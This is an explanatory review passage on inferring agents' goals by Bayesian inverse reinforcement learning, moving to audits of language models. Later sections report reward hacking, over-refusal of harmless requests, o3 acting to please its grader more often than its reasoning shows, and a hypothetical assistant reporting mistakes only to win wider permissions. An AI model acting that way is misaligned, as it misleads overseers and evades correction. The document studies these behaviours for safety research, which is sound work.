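If the agent's goal changes, the old reward is no longer right, but the learner can reuse what it knows about the environment. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) train a program that can pursue a new goal given one demonstration of it, without further training. Their method assumes that a goal is a state to reach.

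The program first practises alone, without rewards or demonstrations. It repeatedly picks a state that it has rarely visited and tries to reach it. Because it knows which goal it was pursuing each time, it can also train a second network to infer the goal from the recorded behaviour. That network approximates the posterior

$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\,\frac{e^{\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)}}{Z_g}$$

Here r_g is the reward for reaching goal g in trajectory τ. Z_g is large for goals that are easy to reach, so reaching one counts for less.

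Suppose an agent keeps trying to move from room 1 to room 2, where it will stay, and each attempt succeeds half the time. With γ = 0.5, it spends two thirds of its discounted time in room 1. Inferring the reward from visit counts would therefore imply that the agent wants to be in room 1. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an existing method, forward-backward representations, gives this wrong result.

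The researchers tested the program on 2,000 goals per environment, using simulated robot arms and the Ant robot. It did better than forward-backward representations in every environment and imitated nearly perfectly with the simplest arm. After the researchers added velocities to the goal description, it was also better than the alternatives at imitating Ants trained to run, jump and flip.

One demonstration was enough only because the program had already trained for 20 million steps with the simplest arm and 600 million with the running, jumping and flipping Ants. Wantlin and colleagues used a single random seed for each type of policy, so small differences between methods may be noise. The dynamics were the same in training and testing. Taking the last state of the demonstration as the goal was a strong baseline, since the demonstrator had usually reached the goal by then.

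### Planning for bad cases

A posterior can show that an inferred reward may not carry over to a new situation. Suppose the observer of the robot with the swapped wires gives the goal a probability of 0.4 and the dislike of pressing L 0.6. Both rewards predicted the same behaviour before the swap, but each now makes a different button the best choice. Pressing L three times gains 0.81 if the goal is real and loses 0.46 if it is not, for an expected gain of about 0.05. A planner that uses only the average reward would press L, while one that considers both rewards could ask first.

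Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is one way to make a planner more cautious. At the 10 per cent level, it is the average return over the worst tenth of the rewards in the posterior. Suppose an observer draws ten rewards from the posterior and calculates the return under each for two routes, a short cut through cells that no demonstration covers and a familiar detour.

| Route | Returns under ten sampled rewards | Average | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 20% |
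|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | −8, 2, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 | 8.2 | −8 | −3 |
| Detour | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6.0 | 4 | 4.5 |

A planner that maximises the average takes the short cut, and one that maximises CVaR at either level takes the detour.

Bajgar and colleagues repeated their comparison of average-seeking and cautious policies with QVIRL and AVRIL, using each method's own posterior for planning. The table shows the policies' scores under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior, on the same scale as before.

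| Posterior and aim of the policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst tenth of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL, caution reduced the average return by 16.8 points and raised the worst-case score by only 0.7, well within the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in its tails than in its mean, and a cautious planner relies on the tails. Caution improved AVRIL's results on all three measures, but only because its average-seeking policy was worse than random, and it remained far behind the other methods.

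With neural networks, the tails of the inferred reward distribution are harder to trust outside the data. In a small grid, AVRIL's reward estimate was most uncertain in the cells the expert had not visited, as it should be, but AVRIL stored a separate mean and variance for each cell. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on familiar states can also change the uncertainty in unfamiliar ones. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend also training QVIRL on transitions that are not in the expert's recordings.

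### Experts who know more than the learner

A learner can also face a new situation because it lacks information that the expert had. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two doors. One hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a penalty of 100. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right door. A learner who doesn't know sees the expert open each door half the time. If it copies this, it loses 45 on average. If it first listens for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1, and its hearing is perfect, it gains 9. But the expert never listens, so the demonstrations contain no example of listening and no evidence of its penalty.

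Vuorio and colleagues first infer the reward with Bayesian IRL, taking into account what each expert knew. They then add a prior for the penalty on exploratory actions such as listening. Finally, they train a policy that updates its beliefs about the environment as it acts, so it can work out when information is worth the penalty.

Ignoring what the expert knows can distort the inferred reward. In one test, the expert took an unpleasant route only when a better one was closed, which it usually was. An observer who ignored the closures inferred a reward that favoured the unpleasant route, while one who accounted for them inferred a reward that led to policies as good as those from the true reward.

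The prior on exploration has a large effect on the learner's behaviour. The learner listened for longer and found the gold more often when the prior made listening almost as attractive as finding the gold, but some learners never stopped listening when it made the two equally attractive. In a larger maze shown as images, a suitable prior led to behaviour close to what a hand-written reward produced, while a learner without one began by choosing a door at random.

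Vuorio and colleagues used deep networks for the values but kept the reward linear in known features. They also gave the learner a correct model for inferring the hidden facts and told it which states were for exploration. The final policy uses only the mean of the inferred reward, so its caution comes from uncertainty about the environment, not about what the expert wants.

### Goals that lie beyond the recording

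The experiments with QVIRL, AVRIL and Bayesian REX all used the same dynamics the expert had acted in, so it is still unknown how a deep Bayesian posterior behaves when actions have new effects. It is also unknown how the posterior behaves when the recording ends before the agent reaches its goal. Wantlin and colleagues show a posterior narrowing towards the right goal partway through a demonstration, but they score imitation on complete recordings.

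Stopping a recording early can leave the inferred reward biased as well as uncertain. Suppose the agent in the long corridor has taken 50 steps right towards a prize 100 steps from its starting point, with γ = 0.99 and β = 5. The observer knows that the prize is worth 1 but not where it is.

| Steps from the start to the supposed prize | Odds over aimless walking after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5.7 to 1 |
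| 100 (true) | 3.2 to 1 |
| 150 | 2.0 to 1 |

The nearest candidate fits best because, under the Boltzmann model, a closer prize makes each correct step more probable. If the observer began with equal odds, it would now favour the prize at 60 steps over the real one by 1.8 to 1. A planner that acted on this guess would stop 40 steps short of the real prize.

A direct test would be to cut each recording well before the agent reaches its goal, infer a posterior over rewards from the part before the cut, and then change the route ahead. The experimenter could compare the learner's choices with the real agent's in the changed environment. Repeating this with earlier cuts would show how far beyond the recorded behaviour the inferred reward can be trusted.

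## Can these methods reveal what a language model is pursuing?

A language model is in some ways easy to observe. An observer can record as much of its behaviour as they want, from any starting point, and can often run an earlier version of the same model for comparison. Its developers know which reward they used in training, but the model may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

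### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *rePIRL* (2026) formulates this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The observer therefore knows the transitions exactly. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens, too many to compute Q-values for them all.

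Potential shaping is a particular problem for language models because a model rewarded only for the finished reply can choose exactly the same words as one that gets a share of that reward with every token. The text alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is working towards an ending.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) described text in this way but learned one score for each whole text. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a linear reward to the models' internal representations so that non-toxic text scored above toxic text. The inferred rewards classified 84 and 89 per cent of test sentences correctly. However, the researchers had picked pairs in which the preferred text was non-toxic and the other toxic, so the algorithm would have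 learned about toxicity whatever the model was pursuing.

The finding about ambiguity is better supported. Sixty passes of training produced 60 reward functions, and eight of these classified toxicity about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded harmless text.

### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. It compares a baseline model that has had no training against toxicity with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Both versions continue the same prompt for about 20 tokens. The method is told which version wrote each continuation but is not given the classifier's scores.

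A frozen network turns each continuation o into an embedding φ(o), the average of the network's internal activations over the text. The reward is θ·φ(o), with one weight in θ for each number in the embedding. The likelihood of a pair of continuations is the ranking formula of Bayesian REX, but nobody ranks the pairs because the method always counts the trained version's text as the preferred one. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian centred on zero, and variational inference fits a Gaussian posterior with a separate variance for each weight. The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

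Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give a derivation that also justifies using the ranking formula here. Developers usually penalise a model during reinforcement learning for departing from its baseline. If κ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy for a reward R is

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(o\mid p)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(o\mid p)\,e^{R(p,o)/\kappa}}{Z(p)}$$

where Z(p) makes the probabilities for prompt p add up to 1. Suppose the baseline gives reply A a probability of 0.02 and reply B 0.01, while the trained version gives them 0.01 and 0.04. Training has halved A's probability and quadrupled B's, so B's reward is higher by κ log 8, or about 2.1κ. Someone who saw one reply from each version, A and B, should bet 8 to 1 that the trained version wrote B. Learning a reward from such pairs therefore amounts to learning to tell the two versions apart.

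The method therefore recovers what training changed. If both versions flatter the user equally, flattery doesn't distinguish the members of a pair and gets no weight, however much the model flatters. The Auditor's reward also depends only on the continuation, not the prompt, so it can't represent a preference for agreeing with what the user has just said.

The table gives results for two of Meta's Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The helpfulness test used the same procedure but replaced the toxicity classifier with a different reward model.

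| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Chance that a good text outscores a bad one | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error for single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

Random guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so the method learned something in both tasks, but using the larger model improved accuracy much less for helpfulness than for toxicity. Bou and colleagues call the pairwise predictions well calibrated and report a mean squared error of 0.053 for toxicity in the smaller model. But each wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25. With 24.8 per cent of pairs wrong, the mean must be at least 0.062, so the reported error and the share of wrong pairs can't come from the same predictions. The researchers may have rescaled the probabilities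 before scoring them.

### Checking the Auditor's uncertainty

Bou and colleagues measure how far the posterior has narrowed by adding up the logarithms of the weights' variances. In the smaller model, this total was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five, which they call a dramatic reduction in ambiguity. If the embedding has 2,048 numbers, the size of that model's internal state, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16 per cent. The larger model's total was lower, at −1,285, but it is spread over 4,096 weights, so the typical weight is less certain than in the smaller model. A narrower posterior is also not necessarily more accurate, because a posterior narrows even when its model of the agent is false.

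Their test of unfamiliar inputs has a similar weakness. The variance of the inferred reward rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. For a linear reward, that variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)]=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(o)^2$$

where σᵢ² is the variance of weight i. The researchers had standardised the features so that each averaged zero, so this sum is itself a kind of squared distance from the average training text. The prior alone would produce much the same correlation.

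The variance is still useful for flagging altered text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords, it ranked an altered text above an unaltered one 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 58 per cent for the toxicity classifier and 63 to 70 per cent for the mean inferred reward. They did not test a simpler measure, distance from the training data, which requires no inferred reward.

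The retraining test is more persuasive. Bou and colleagues took the baseline model and trained it again with the mean of the posterior as its reward. With the posterior from round two or later, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier, and the text stayed fluent. With the posterior from round one, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Single-round inference had ranked 76.0 per cent of pairs correctly, slightly more than the five-round version, so accuracy on recorded text did not predict this failure. Bou and colleagues report retraining only for toxicity. Joselowitz and colleagues had run a similar test, but in their larger model the original training had only reduced the share of toxic outputs from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so the 22.3 per cent they reached by retraining is weak evidence.

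### Finding the reward behind bad habits

IR³ uses the inferred reward to find and remove reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. It trains a neural network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the baseline. The network can learn a nonlinear reward and takes the prompt into account, but it returns a single reward with no posterior.

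Beigi and colleagues tested this on models trained with five known reward models. The inferred rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on the inferred rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the originals, where 50 per cent would mean the judge could not tell them apart. A method that imitates the trained model without an explicit reward did slightly better, at 49.6 per cent against 48.1, but it gives an auditor no separate reward to inspect.

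To make the reward readable, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the reward network's internal state as a combination of a few active features. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score. They looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to the scores of responses already known to be hacks. For a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, covering verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists.

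Penalising such features during further training worked well. In a model that refused too often, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. But the auditor has to supply roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so the method can't be relied on to find one that nobody already suspects.

### Weighing named values

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes a model from cognitive science of how people balance competing aims in polite speech and applies it to language models. In a typical question, someone has tasted a friend's cake and privately gives it a score from one to five stars. The language model chooses what that person would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The cognitive model uses the Boltzmann formula to predict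 this choice, with a reward that is a weighted sum of three aims: to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as a certain kind of speaker. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then gives a posterior over the weights, so the method is a form of Bayesian IRL in which the three aims are specified in advance.

Models that reasoned before answering presented themselves as more concerned with information, by 0.21 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked them to make someone feel good, they gave more weight to appearances and less to informing, a pattern the researchers associate with sycophancy. The researchers also followed two open models through eight versions of preference training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm.

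The weights are easy to interpret because the researchers chose which aims they could represent. Murthy and colleagues accept that other aims may describe a language model better. On held-out answers, the inferred weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, so other explanations remain possible.

### One continuation at a time

None of these methods infers a plan. The Auditor treats each 20-token continuation as a complete episode, so it recovers a preference that training instilled but doesn't show what the model might do later. IR³ scores single responses, and the politeness model explains single choices.

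Such a preference could conceal a long-term goal. Suppose one assistant reports its mistakes because it values honesty, and another does so because honest reports will earn it wider permissions next month. A one-step method would infer a high reward for admitting mistakes in both cases, because the inferred reward includes the value of later consequences, as it does with MacGlashan and Littman's short-horizon learners. The two assistants would behave differently only after the second had received its permissions.

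Other work shows that single choices may reveal little about behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The utilities predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

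*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to modelling planning. It uses multi-round games and computes Q-values over the remaining rounds. An action's value then depends on the language model's preferences, how far ahead it plans and what it expects of its partner, so the observer has to model all three.

### What an agent's record would have to contain

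Agents built on language models now work for hours, reading files, running programs and sending messages. A record of this work must include what the agent saw as well as what it did, because two agents with the same goal may act differently if only one of them has read a certain file. Some recent methods learn rewards from records with several steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes an experiment with chains of one to five calls to arithmetic tools. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reduces an agent's situation to a finite set of states, which makes the problem manageable. This method is meant to improve the agents and learns from rankings of how well their work turned out, so the reward describes good work and not necessarily what the agent was pursuing.

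Most of an agent's actions would serve almost any goal. Suppose only five of 1,000 recorded actions help distinguish between two possible goals. If each of the five is three times more probable under the true goal, together they favour it by 243 to 1. But if the observer's model of the agent makes each of the other 995 actions 1 per cent too probable under the false goal, those errors together favour the false goal by about 20,000 to 1. The observer then confidently picks the wrong goal, as in the example of the 99 dull days.

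Inferring a goal early in an agent's path is harder still. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best of four methods identified the agent's goal 14 per cent of the time after a tenth of its path, 36 per cent after half and 59 per cent after nine tenths. An overseer using this method to decide whether to stop an agent halfway would usually be wrong about its goal.

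The agent's written reasoning helps reveal its motives, but it isn't a complete record of them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues examined two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during training, on tests about pleasing the grader, the program that scores a model's output. The models reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of the records, but they aimed their final action at pleasing it in 39 to 42 per cent.

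### Mistakes, beliefs and abilities

An observer also needs to know what the agent believes and what it can do. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, in grids with walls and told it to reach a goal square. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time in grids 7 cells wide and 79 per cent in grids 15 cells wide. An observer who assumed the same β for both sizes could mistake the difficulty of the larger grids for a weaker desire to reach the goal.

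They also tried to read the model's beliefs about the grid from its internal activations. A small network trained to decode a map from these activations identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly and placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. In mazes, which have fewer routes, the figure was 37.4 per cent. Altering the activations in a single layer at the positions they tested did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the decoded maps guide its behaviour.

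In one variation, similar to the corridor with the key, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned this association in training, where keys usually mean progress in a game, but Bayesian IRL could explain the same behaviour as a liking for keys. They point out that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is an optimal planner that sees everything and generalises perfectly, and if the observer can design its environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

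### Making the candidate goals diverge

A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues distinguished between the two by changing the model's beliefs.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't put the same claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

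Changing a model's beliefs about only one party did not work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership favoured it too. Giving the model beliefs in which two parties disagree removes this ambiguity.

In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it then can't finish its coding task without breaking that promise. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise. Both versions come from a stage of o3's training that included no safety training.

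| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version followed the grader in both directions. A general taste for honesty or for finishing tasks can't explain this, because either would shift both columns the same way. The late version also probably hadn't just become more responsive to documents, because in tests of coding style, its preference for the grader over other parties grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

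Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models whose goals they had set. It identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks, but on the other three kinds of task it failed for the model trained to please users. They also tested a model another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The grader's wishes shifted that model's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

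The experiment creates a situation in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions, which an IRL method lacks when it is limited to observing behaviour. It is not Bayesian and does not infer a reward. The researchers still have to specify the candidates, and they acknowledge that some party they left out might influence the model more than the grader does. The tasks were mostly short. In more complex ones, the models did not always recall the planted beliefs, so a model that ignored the grader might have forgotten the documents.

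The test also does not show why the model wants to please the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid modification and gain influence later. This is the same problem as with the key and the door, and another pair of beliefs might help. One set of documents could state that the grader's verdict will shape the model's future training, and the other that the verdict has no consequences. If the model believes the verdict has no consequences, it should lose interest in approval if it sought it only as a means, but keep seeking it if it valued approval itself.
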